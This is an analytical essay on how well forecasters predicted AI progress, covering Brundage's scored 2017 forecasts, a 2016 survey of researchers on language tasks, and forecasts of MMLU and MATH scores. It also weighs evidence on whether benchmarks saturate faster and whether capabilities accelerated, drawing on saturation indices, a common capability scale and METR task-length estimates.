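Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability of forecast i, and oᵢ is 1 if it came true and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. A forecast made with 80 percent confidence adds 0.04 to the sum if it comes true and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. Brundage's 12 forecasts for 2017 scored 0.22, which he described as slightly better than chance.

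He noticed that his forecasts from numerical trends had done better than those based on gut feeling, a few experts' opinions or the excitement around a topic. His figures support this: the three forecasts in the table score 0.12, while the other nine score 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50 percent. He had given speech recognition a 60 percent chance of being essentially solved by the end of 2017, partly because one expert was optimistic. Optimistic experts also influenced his 70 percent forecast that a system would clearly beat people at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires long exploration. Both forecasts were wrong, and in every error he overestimated progress.

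This is weak evidence for trends in general. A median between 400 and 500 percent is also between 300 and 500, so two of the three successes came from one result. Bellemare also thought all three forecasts would have failed at equal computation, in which case they would have scored 0.45 and the whole set 0.31. But results from extra computation should count for someone who wants to know what AI will be able to do.

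### What Brundage left out

The forecasts for 2017 covered mainly games, with one on speech recognition and one on transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. None concerned a language benchmark. Brundage did mention language when he forecast, with 95 percent confidence, that nobody would build human-level AI by the end of 2017. He listed fluent, all-purpose language among the abilities that would still be missing. When he suggested series for future forecasts, he listed robot control and then "some NLP [natural language processing] tasks, possibly". He said he knew less about them.

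He had also written in March 2016 that he expected companies such as Google, IBM and Facebook to produce impressive but limited dialogue systems within a few years. The forecast was right about the direction, but he later said it was probably too vague to judge.

His prediction about transfer learning came closest to addressing the question of generality. He gave a 70 percent chance that researchers would achieve something "really impressive" in transfer learning in 2017, possibly in the games he was tracking. Sebastian Ruder, an expert on the subject, told him that progress had been significant but that no single result stood out, so the forecaster marked his prediction as wrong. OpenAI's first GPT model appeared less than six months after his deadline. It transferred knowledge learned from general text, which he had not named as a likely source.

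Even the Atari series didn't measure how general a single system was. Researchers trained a separate copy of one learning method on each game, so a median of 434 percent meant that the method worked on many games, even though each trained copy had to play only one. Brundage considered general game playing one of the better, though partial, measures of learning across different areas, but someone who forecast the scores perfectly would still have expected separate systems.

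### What researchers expected of language in 2016

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey, conducted in May and June 2016, of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. About a fifth of those invited replied, 352 people in all. Each considered four tasks drawn at random from a list of 32. Several of the 32 were about language, including some for which no benchmark series existed.

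A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of choosing to. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues turned each person's three answers into a smooth probability curve, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50 percent as the group's forecast.

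The table compares these combined dates with the separate medians in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The last column gives the verdicts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a February 2023 blog post by Rethink Priorities.

| Task | Combined date | Date from people asked for a year | Chance by 2026 from people asked for a probability | Met by February 2023? |
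|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | 50 percent | No |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2023 | 25 percent | No |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | 2021 | 50 percent | Yes |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2026 | 50 percent | Yes |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2026 | 40 percent | Yes |
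| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2026 | 50 percent | Yes |

The wording of the question affected the essay forecasts most. People asked for a year gave even odds by 2023, while those asked for probabilities gave a 25 percent chance by 2026 and did not reach 50 percent until 2036. The combined date of 2026 therefore comes from two random halves of the same group whose forecasts were 13 years apart.

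### Were the tasks met?

AI could write simple programs earlier than experts had forecast. *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 blog post from Planned Obsolescence, dates this ability to 2021 and compares that with an expert forecast of 2026. The 2026 forecast comes from only one form of the question. The combined forecast was 2024, which was three years too late rather than five.

The date of 2021 is open to dispute because it depends on what the task was meant to test. In the survey, the system had to write an algorithm such as quicksort, a standard way to sort a list, given only a definition of a sorted list and examples of lists being sorted. A language model trained on public code has almost certainly seen quicksort many times, so writing it on request doesn't show that the model can work out the algorithm from examples. But if the task was meant to test whether a system could write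 useful code, later models went far beyond it.

The essay was the most disputed item. It had to earn high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, and the Rethink Priorities post found no clear case of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had done so. One teacher had judged two of ChatGPT's history essays below average. Commenters pointed to teachers receiving suspiciously good work. One commenter had a history teacher mark a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution, which got 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. The post's author later commented that GPT-4 probably met the standard, and Planned Obsolescence also counts the task as achieved. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the forecast of 2023 was very good and the combined date of 2026 was about three years late.

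The questions also set demanding standards, since two of the three required the system to beat an expert who could use the internet. Rethink Priorities marked all three as met but acknowledged that such judgments were partly subjective. It counted 10 of the survey's 32 tasks as met, with a 90 percent range of 7 to 15. Planned Obsolescence credits ChatGPT and GPT-4 with the open-ended questions, so its date for them is about the same.

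The experts' combined forecast for translation was 2024, so a verdict of "no" in February 2023 did not count against them. The task required amateur quality for most kinds of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The models of 2026 very probably meet that standard, but finding out exactly when the first one did would require comparing successive systems with bilingual amateurs on all those texts and languages. BLEU scores can't show this, because they measure similarity to a professional's wording.

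### How good were the survey forecasts?

Rethink Priorities gave the experts a Brier score of 0.21 over all 32 tasks. It used the answers of respondents who were asked for the year when each task would reach a given probability, and from these it took the probability for 5.5 years after the survey. When that date fell between two answers, it used the lower probability. By this method, the six language tasks score 0.45 and the other 26 score 0.16. Using the lower probability exaggerates the difference, because a probability that is rising toward 50 percent is treated as if it were still 10 percent. If we interpolate linearly between the answers instead, the language tasks still score 0.41.

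The large penalty comes mostly from the three yes verdicts that the experts had given a low probability. Rethink Priorities likewise concluded that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the experts expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Brundage had overestimated progress where optimistic experts influenced him, but the surveyed researchers underestimated it in language, the area that mattered most for later developments.

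The survey did better when its errors are measured in years. Its combined dates for the five tasks that had plausibly been met by March 2023 fell between 2023 and 2026, so they were off by at most about three years. That is a respectable result over seven years for abilities with little or no benchmark history. In 2017, Shen and colleagues estimated that human-level text prediction was 10 to 20 years away, which now looks more pessimistic.

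Like the benchmarks, the survey had the weakness of treating each task separately. None of the six questions covered whether a single system would do all of them. A respondent could have given a correct date for every task while expecting a translation program, an essay program and a programming assistant that had nothing in common. Grace and colleagues also hoped that experts could use regular trends in AI performance, but the paper's examples were solving logic problems, playing games and computer vision.

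Later surveys suggest that experts revised their forecasts in response to the models' progress more than they anticipated it. In the 2022 survey, a few months before ChatGPT, researchers predicted that AI was years away from writing essays and answering open-ended questions, according to Planned Obsolescence. In autumn 2023, researchers answered questions about the same 32 tasks, whether or not AI systems had already done them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that within a year the forecasts had moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier.

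### Language and the first AI Index

The first AI Index, published about a year and a half after the survey, tracked translation and reading among many other things. Stanford HAI's summary of the report gives two examples of technical performance, understanding images and proving mathematical theorems, and does not single out language.

*Artificial intelligence still isn't a game changer*, a Business Standard column that reviewed the index, estimated that Google Translate was about 80 percent as good as an expert where it had learned from plenty of human translations. Without them, the columnist found the results hilarious. He or she entered Russian text, labeled it as Hmong, and got back sentences like those in fortune cookies.

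The columnist concluded that such methods did not count as intelligent. The underlying observation was fair in 2017, because the program could translate only what people had already translated in bulk. Of the arguments made at the time, this one most directly opposes the third step toward a general system, which is doing tasks without labeled examples. Little more than a year later, GPT-2 translated poorly, but it had hardly any paired sentences to learn from. A forecaster who thought that language systems would always need such pairs would have predicted steady gains in the major languages, but not systems that could learn to translate with hardly any pairs.

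### Better benchmarks in 2021

The forecasters of 2016 may have done badly on language only because they lacked suitable tests. By 2021 there were two broad, difficult tests. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. When it came out in September 2020, GPT-3 got 44 percent right, while most models were close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. MATH, from early 2021, has problems from high-school mathematics contests, and the best model at the time solved about 7 percent. Computer science students solved between 40 and 90 percent, although they had only an hour for 20 problems and worked by hand.

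Planned Obsolescence reports the results of a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021 on Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Superforecasters, people with a record of predicting events better than experts and the public, predicted what the best benchmark scores would be a year later.

| Test | Score when the test appeared | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
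|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44 percent | 57 percent | 68 percent |
| MATH | about 7 percent | about 13 percent | 50 percent |

Forecasters expected a gain of 13 points on MMLU, but the gain was 24. On MATH, they expected a gain of about 6 points and considered any score above 20 percent extremely unlikely, but the gain was 43 points.

The MATH result depended on a single paper. Google published Minerva, a language model trained further on mathematical text, on 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline. The previous published record was about 7 percent, and an unpublished result had reached about 20. If Google had published two days later, the forecast of 13 percent would have been too high. But the paper's timing doesn't excuse the contest's longer forecast. The participants expected 52 percent in 2025, and Minerva came within two points of that three years early.

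Steinhardt had expected less progress than the forecasters, and their forecast for 2025 surprised him. He doubted that even the top of his own range would have included 50 percent. The paper that introduced MATH had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size and that better algorithms would be necessary if the trend continued. Both tests were new, so neither had a long series of results to extend over time. Even a suitable benchmark gives a forecaster little more than a starting point when it has only one or two results. The only available curve, which plotted accuracy against model size, pointed to slow progress on MATH.

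Forecasts improved with experience. In mid-2022 Steinhardt predicted a range of possible MATH and MMLU scores for July 2023, and both results fell well within it. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning that he had given a 41 percent chance to a score that low or lower, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Superforecasters in another tournament in late 2022 still underestimated the scores on both tests.

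More recent forecasts have been mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that asked participants to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for the machine learning tasks of RE-Bench was 1.1, and the best result was 1.13. They were slightly too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, where they expected 88 percent and the result was 80.9 percent.

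Forecasts of how long a task AI could complete quickly came to look low. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that began in April 2026, when the best model succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours.

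### Who expected scale to work?

Many researchers in 2016 already thought that computing power and data mattered. In its survey, AI Impacts asked how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if its inputs had grown more slowly. The median answers were 50 percent less if computing costs had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold, 50 percent less if algorithms had progressed half as much, and 40 percent less if researchers had put half as much work into enlarging training datasets. Only about 60 or 70 people answered each question, but the typical respondent gave hardware as much credit as algorithms. Few people predicted that a larger text predictor would become a general system.

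Some of the best-known arguments for scale came from comparisons with the brain and the history of AI rather than from benchmark trends. In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and expected cheap machines to match its processing power in the 2020s. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton favored learning over hand-built knowledge because general methods that used more computation had eventually beaten those built on human knowledge in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Neither Moravec nor Sutton identified next-word prediction as the task to scale.

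Brundage also took hardware into account. In January 2016 he guessed that neural networks would be about 100 times faster to train within three years, and he considered hardware important to the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. By January 2018 he was considering basing future forecasts on Baidu's learning curves. He suggested that speech recognition might need a few hundred thousand hours of transcribed recordings, compared with roughly 20,000 in the largest datasets of 2016. This forecast was based on scale, but it still relied on labeled examples of one task.

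Benchmarks influenced the researchers who ran the experiments. Jozefowicz and colleagues could compare the perplexity of networks of different sizes, so they did not need a long series of yearly records. They had good reason to expect better text prediction, but they reported no translation, question-answering or programming scores to show what else would improve.

It is hard to establish how many people drew the further conclusion before GPT-3, because we remember the people who turned out to be right. Even in 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* called scaling a minority view that most deep learning researchers ignored or opposed, though it may have exaggerated the opposition. The essay also describes earlier work that had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of input, but lacked the data and computation to make it work. A forecaster who judged those ideas by their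 scores at the time would have had little reason to pick them out.

Forecasters who believed in scale could still be wrong about other things. The same essay predicted in 2022 that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their most powerful models. The release of ChatGPT about six months later pushed them to do so, and a later note in the essay calls this prediction its most important error.

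## Whether benchmarks saturated faster after 2018

The forecasters of 2021 underestimated how quickly MMLU and MATH scores would rise. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reported that, across benchmarks generally, models had once taken decades to pass the human score but now routinely did so within a few years. Scientists and journalists have since used its chart as quick evidence that AI progress is accelerating. If benchmarks did saturate faster, the trends of 2016 stopped holding soon after the cutoff. Whether saturation sped up depends partly on when a benchmark is considered no longer useful.

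### Two ways to date saturation

Most charts measure the time from a benchmark's release until a system first passes the human baseline. A stricter measure, closer to what saturation means, is the time until scores no longer distinguish the best systems. The two measures can give very different dates.

On ImageNet, a system passed the usual human score in February 2015, about four and a half years after the first contest, but scores kept rising for years. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reports a best accuracy of 91 percent in 2021 and a gain of only 0.1 points in 2022. These figures allow one guess per picture, whereas the human comparison allowed five. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, a gain of 0.1 points is 50 pictures, which is less than the sampling error of about 64. If saturation means that progress is no longer visible, a stricter measure than passing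 the human score, ImageNet lasted more than 11 years.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn the stricter measure into a formula. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically alike and close to the highest score anyone can reach. If the models are alike but the ceiling is still far off, they call it stagnated. Let s₁ and s₅ be the best and fifth-best scores, as fractions, on a test with n questions. Their index S is

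SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

SE is the estimated uncertainty in the gap between the two scores, and R is the gap divided by SE. S is near 1 when R is small and near 0 when R is large. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent. This gives an SE of 0.034, an R of 0.30 and an S of 0.92, which Akhtar and colleagues class as very high saturation.

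The result depends heavily on the √n in the first line. The usual formula for sampling error divides by n instead of √n, so the index treats 500 questions as if there were only about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose √n to keep a few very large tests from dominating the results. With the usual formula, S for MATH-500 falls to 0.14, which they class as low. They report that the ranking of benchmarks hardly changes between the two versions, but only 18 percent stay in the same class.

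The index S also doesn't account for how far the top scores are from the ceiling. On LiveBench, a test whose makers regularly replace the questions, the top five models scored about 79 percent, within 1.1 points of each other, which gives an S of 0.99. On a very hard test of 50 problems, top-five scores between 2 and 5 percent would still give an S of 0.91.

### Ten benchmark lifetimes

The table uses the human baseline because older benchmarks rarely have enough results for the stricter measure. It gives every score as an error so that the tests are comparable. For tests that count correct answers, the error is 100 minus the score. The last column is the average yearly fall in error between the first figure and the human figure.

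| Benchmark | Released | Early error (percent) | Human error (percent) | Human score reached | Years | Yearly fall in error (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | 0.7 | about 0.2 | 2013 | 15 | 8 |
| Switchboard | 2000 | 16.1 (in 2011) | 5.9 | late 2016 | 16 | 17 |
| ImageNet | 2010 | 28.2 | 5.1 | February 2015 | 4.5 | 32 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | June 2016 | 49.0 | 8.8 | September 2018 | 2.3 | 53 |
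| GLUE | April 2018 | about 30 | 12.9 | June 2019 | 1.2 | 51 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 28.5 | 10.2 | January 2021 | 1.7 | 46 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 56.1 | 10.2 | December 2023 | 3.3 | 41 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 61.2 | 30.3 | September 2024 | 0.8 | 57 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 86.6 | none | | | 31 (to April 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 95 | none | | | 96 (to September 2026) |

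MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. The best system of 2013 misread 21 of its 10,000 test digits, one more than the estimated number for humans. The GLUE score is a simple average over nine language tasks, which *State-of-the-Art*, a study of benchmarking culture, calls somewhat arbitrary. SuperGLUE is a harder successor to GLUE. GPQA consists of science questions written by specialists, and Diamond is its most carefully checked part. OpenAI obtained the human score on Diamond by testing experts with doctorates.

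Humanity's Last Exam asks specialist questions in many subjects. Its best score rose from 13.4 percent at release to 44.7 percent in April 2026, according to *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent and that Epoch AI, which runs the test, had declared the tier saturated. Epoch had revised the problems in between, so the two scores come from different versions of the test.

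The table supports the basic claim. MNIST and Switchboard lasted about 15 years and ImageNet 4.5, while the five tests released from 2016 on that have a human baseline each lasted about three years or less. But lifetimes did not keep getting shorter after 2018. GLUE lasted about 14 months, SuperGLUE about 20, and MMLU longer than both. These dates contradict a 2023 update of the Dynabench chart, written for the company Contextual AI, in which Kiela and three colleagues claimed that SuperGLUE saturated even faster than GLUE.

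It is also unclear whether the speedup came before or after 2018. ImageNet's lifetime was already less than a third of MNIST's. On SQuAD, the answer depends on which score we start from. From the first score, error fell by 53 percent a year, as fast as on GLUE, and most of that fall came before 2018. However, that score came from a simple statistical model that other researchers beat easily. If we start from the neural network of November 2016, error fell by about 35 percent a year, close to ImageNet's 32 percent, and the later tests, at 41 to 57 percent, look somewhat faster.

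### How the Dynabench chart works

Kiela and colleagues put several popular benchmarks on one chart by rescaling every score. According to Contextual AI's explanation, the formula is

rescaled score = (score − human) / |start − human|

Here "start" is the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so every line begins at −1 and crosses 0 when a system matches people. To get from −1 to 0, scores had to rise about 40 points on SQuAD and about 17 on GLUE. Both gains are the same height on the chart, so GLUE's line would be steeper even if scores on both tests had risen by the same number of points a year.

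The 2023 update added newer language tests and found slightly less steep curves. Contextual AI links this to harder benchmarks and to the shift to zero-shot and few-shot testing after GPT-3. GLUE's records came from models trained on labeled examples of each of its tasks. From these examples, a model can learn the format of the questions and the habits of the people who wrote them. A few-shot model lacks most of this help. MMLU's slower saturation therefore doesn't show that progress slowed after GLUE.

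### Evidence from larger samples

Ten famous benchmarks are a small sample. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks for images and language, taken from Papers With Code, a website that recorded published results. Only about half of them had results from three or more dates.

For 654 benchmarks with longer records, they used a program that groups curves by shape. Some benchmarks have several metrics, which gave 1,079 curves:

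| Shape of the record | Curves | Share (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43 |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35 |
| Little change, then a sudden rise | 241 | 22 |

More than a fifth of the curves thus had the shape that is hardest to extrapolate. Ott and colleagues note that a record may be flat because the test has reached its ceiling, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest.

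They also measured the size of each new record. If R is the new record, P the previous one, A the first result and M the last, the relative improvement is

r = (R − P) / (M − A).

Improvements on language benchmarks were modest until 2018, and large ones were slightly more common around 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues suggest that language systems had improved sharply while there was still room for scores to rise. They found no similarly simple pattern for images, where systems were still setting new records in 2021, even on old benchmarks.

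This fits the arrival of pretraining, but the measure makes benchmarks with few records seem to jump more. The improvements on any benchmark add up to 1 by definition, so a benchmark with three records has two improvements that average 0.5, while one with 11 records has ten that average 0.1. Many language benchmarks were new in 2018 and 2019, so some of the clustering could come from their short histories.

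Akhtar and colleagues looked at fewer benchmarks in more detail. They selected 60 text benchmarks from 61 reports in which AI developers described their models and from other widely cited tests. By their index, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, but the difference is not statistically significant.

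Many young tests in the sample were already saturated, which is good evidence that benchmarks now saturate quickly. The sample can't show that they used to last longer, because its oldest test was 114 months old and so dates from about 2016. It also comes mainly from tests that developers still report, which leaves out tests that everyone had already abandoned.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that tests with more questions were less saturated, and they recommend larger tests. The advice is sensible, but the finding follows partly from the formula, because a larger n makes SE smaller, which lowers S even when the scores stay the same.

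### What a lifetime measures

Suppose benchmarks really do last a shorter time. Does it follow that AI is improving faster? *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, provides a way to check. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

The slope a is large when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, so that a small gain in capability carries a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. In this model the log-odds of the score equal a(C − D). If the best model's capability rises by g a year, the time it takes to get from a first score p to a target score t is

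years = [ln(t / (1 − t)) − ln(p / (1 − p))] / (a × g).

A benchmark's lifetime therefore depends on four quantities, and only one of them, g, is the speed of progress. The study estimates g at 0.55 a year, which gives the following lifetimes for hypothetical benchmarks.

| First score (percent) | Human baseline (percent) | Slope | Lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 90 | 4 | 1.6 |
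| 70 | 90 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 70 | 80 | 2 | 0.5 |

A benchmark's lifetime falls from more than three years to six months while the rate of progress stays constant. The study warns that, for this reason, several benchmarks saturating in quick succession can be misleading.

Starting scores affect how quickly benchmarks saturate. GLUE and SuperGLUE both began at around 70, so researchers had less than half as many points to gain as on SQuAD or MMLU. But starting scores don't explain all of the change in speed, since MMLU and GPQA began much lower and still saturated within about three years.

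Human baselines vary even more. MMLU's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8 percent, while online workers scored 34.5 percent. GPT-3 had already beaten the online workers with 43.9 percent when the test came out, but models took more than three years to reach the expert estimate. The date they reached it is debatable, because Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.0 percent in December 2023 by sampling 32 answers to each question. The first score above 89.8 percent that Lee lists is GPT-4.1's 90.2 percent in 2025. By then MMLU was nearly saturated by the stricter measure too. Leading models have scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024, and about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors.

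A model that passes a baseline may still do poorly on harder questions of the same kind. Kiela and colleagues compare ordinary tests of whether one sentence follows from another with ANLI, a test that people wrote to fool models. The leading models of the time scored above 90 percent on the ordinary tests but no more than 50 percent on the two later rounds of ANLI. As with LAMBADA, selecting hard examples exaggerates the weakness, but the gap still shows that GLUE, which includes ordinary tests of this kind, could saturate before models had mastered the skill.

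### Fame, effort and leaked questions

The choice of benchmarks probably exaggerates how much faster they saturated after 2018. People still remember MNIST partly because it stayed useful for 15 years. A test from 1998 that researchers solved in a few months would be unlikely to appear on a chart today. Recent tests often become known because a new model has just done well on them.

Unsolved tests get less attention. On Humanity's Last Exam, error fell by only about 31 percent a year, no faster than on ImageNet. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from experience, and reported that models struggle with it. A fair comparison of benchmark lifetimes has to include such tests, even though nobody yet knows how long they will last.

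More people now work on benchmarks, and more attempts make a high score by luck more likely. Ott and colleagues found that the number of benchmarks with new records grew especially quickly in 2017 and 2018. Suppose luck alone makes each team's score vary around the same average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten teams will be about 3 points above average, and the best of 100 about 5 points. Ten times as many teams would add only 2 points to the record, a small part of GLUE's 17-point gap. Additional researchers also invent better methods, but the gains from those are real progress.

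Test questions may also have leaked into training data. Akhtar and colleagues cite a study by Balloccu and colleagues, which found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark examples. Such leaks could have made tests with public answers, such as MMLU, saturate sooner. They are a poor explanation for GLUE's saturation, because GLUE kept its test answers private. Akhtar and colleagues also found no clear difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though they had only four private ones to compare.

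Pretraining explains the timing much better. GLUE's creators had considered the benchmark beyond the methods of early 2018. That October, BERT raised the best average from 72.8 to 80.5, a gain equal to almost half the gap between the starting score and the human score. An average over nine tasks can rise that fast only if one method improves many of them at once. Models of the same family soon outscored people on both versions of SQuAD and reached 90 percent on the Winograd schemas.

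These short lifetimes are therefore not independent evidence. If BERT and its successors beat four tests within about a year, a chart shows four steep lines that all come from one advance. That advance improved many language skills at once, but it doesn't follow that later advances would come faster.

### Scales that join many benchmarks

A better test of acceleration is to put models from different years on one scale, so that new benchmarks can measure progress after old ones saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted a formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because many models had scores on several of the same benchmarks, the fit could estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

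The researchers then looked for a date when the best models began improving at a different rate and found one in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 a year before that date and by 0.689 a year afterward. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

That result alone is weak evidence. When the researchers ran the same method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend using it as a warning that needs to be checked against other evidence.

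Epoch AI has since collected more data, and its Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with different units. After extending the index back to December 2021, Epoch AI estimated that the best models' scores rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. It warned that values from before 2023 are very uncertain.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight kinds of curve on four measures. The researchers fitted each curve to earlier data, tested how well it predicted later results, and repeated the test as they added more data. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines worked best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

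The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI points out that this measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

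With data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rates at 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models. The slower rate is low partly because the line starts in March 2023 with GPT-4, a model so strong that the best one 11 months later scored only 0.3 points higher. But the earlier estimate of 8 points a year, which includes older models, also implies that the rate of progress nearly doubled.

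### How long a task AI can finish

The research group METR estimates the length of software task, measured by the time a person needs, at which a model fails half the time. This scale replaces percentage scores with task length. On it, Epoch AI dates a 40 percent acceleration to October 2024.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed the usual interpretation of METR's data. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the data for 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and found that growth was fastest in June 2025 and then began to slow. Their curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential one. They presented it as a plausible alternative, not a forecast, and were right that a good exponential fit cannot rule out a later plateau.

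Later results are strong evidence against this particular curve. An S-shaped curve grows fastest at half of its maximum. According to Lee, GPT-5, released two months after the point of fastest growth, could finish tasks that take a person about 3 hours, so the curve's maximum should be below about 6 hours. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Globaia, which summarizes METR's findings, gives roughly 17 hours for the best result in April.

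The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and the model could do some of the hardest ones, so few tasks were left that could show where it would fail. One of METR's researchers told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the result to about 8 or 20 hours. The scale that researchers use to look for acceleration is therefore also close to saturation.

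According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR had access to internal data that the public can't examine, and it acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

Together these results make an acceleration in 2024 likely, at least in programming and mathematics. They can't show whether progress sped up around 2018, because METR's series begins with GPT-2 in February 2019 and Epoch's index in December 2021. Extending either scale much further back would be difficult, because most systems before 2018 were tested only on the benchmark they were built for.

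### The lifetimes known in 2016

By the cutoff, models had reached a human baseline on three of the benchmarks in the table: MNIST after 15 years, Switchboard after 16 and ImageNet after 4.5. A forecaster could have fitted a line to the logarithm of these lifetimes against release year and extended it. On that line, each year's new benchmarks would last about 10 percent less time than the previous year's.

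| Benchmark | Predicted lifetime (years) | Actual lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (2016) | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| GLUE (2018) | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| SuperGLUE (2019) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| MMLU (2020) | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (2023) | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Apart from MMLU, the predictions are surprisingly good. But a forecaster would have had little reason to trust them, because a list of solved benchmarks leaves out those still unsolved, which makes newer benchmarks appear shorter-lived even if benchmarks aren't being solved any faster. Suppose every benchmark, whatever its release year, is equally likely to last any whole number of years from 1 to 15. At the end of 2016, all the benchmarks from 2001 would be solved, with an average lifetime of 8 years. Of those from 2010, only the ones that lasted 6 years or less would be solved, and their average would be 3.5 years. For solved benchmarks from 2014, the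 average would be 1.5 years.

The missing tests mattered in 2016 because they included the Winograd schemas, LAMBADA and SQuAD. No system had matched people on these three, and nobody knew whether that would take two years or 20.

The predictions also depend on which human score we use for ImageNet. With the second annotator's error of 12.0 percent, ImageNet lasted about 3 years, and the line predicts 1 year for GLUE instead of 1.9. With the organizers' optimistic estimate of human error, 2.4 percent, no contest winner had matched people by the cutoff. That leaves only MNIST and Switchboard, with lifetimes of 15 and 16 years and no sign of a decline.

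A forecaster can measure how much error falls each year even on a test that hasn't been solved. By 2016 the yearly fall had risen from 8 percent on MNIST to 17 percent on Switchboard and 32 percent on ImageNet. But on MCTest, a language test, error had fallen by only about 9 percent a year. On the CNN reading test, it fell quickly for nine months after the release, then by about 13 percent a year for the nine months before the cutoff. Some of that slowdown came from CNN's unanswerable questions, but neither language test's results suggested that error on GLUE would soon fall by half in a year.
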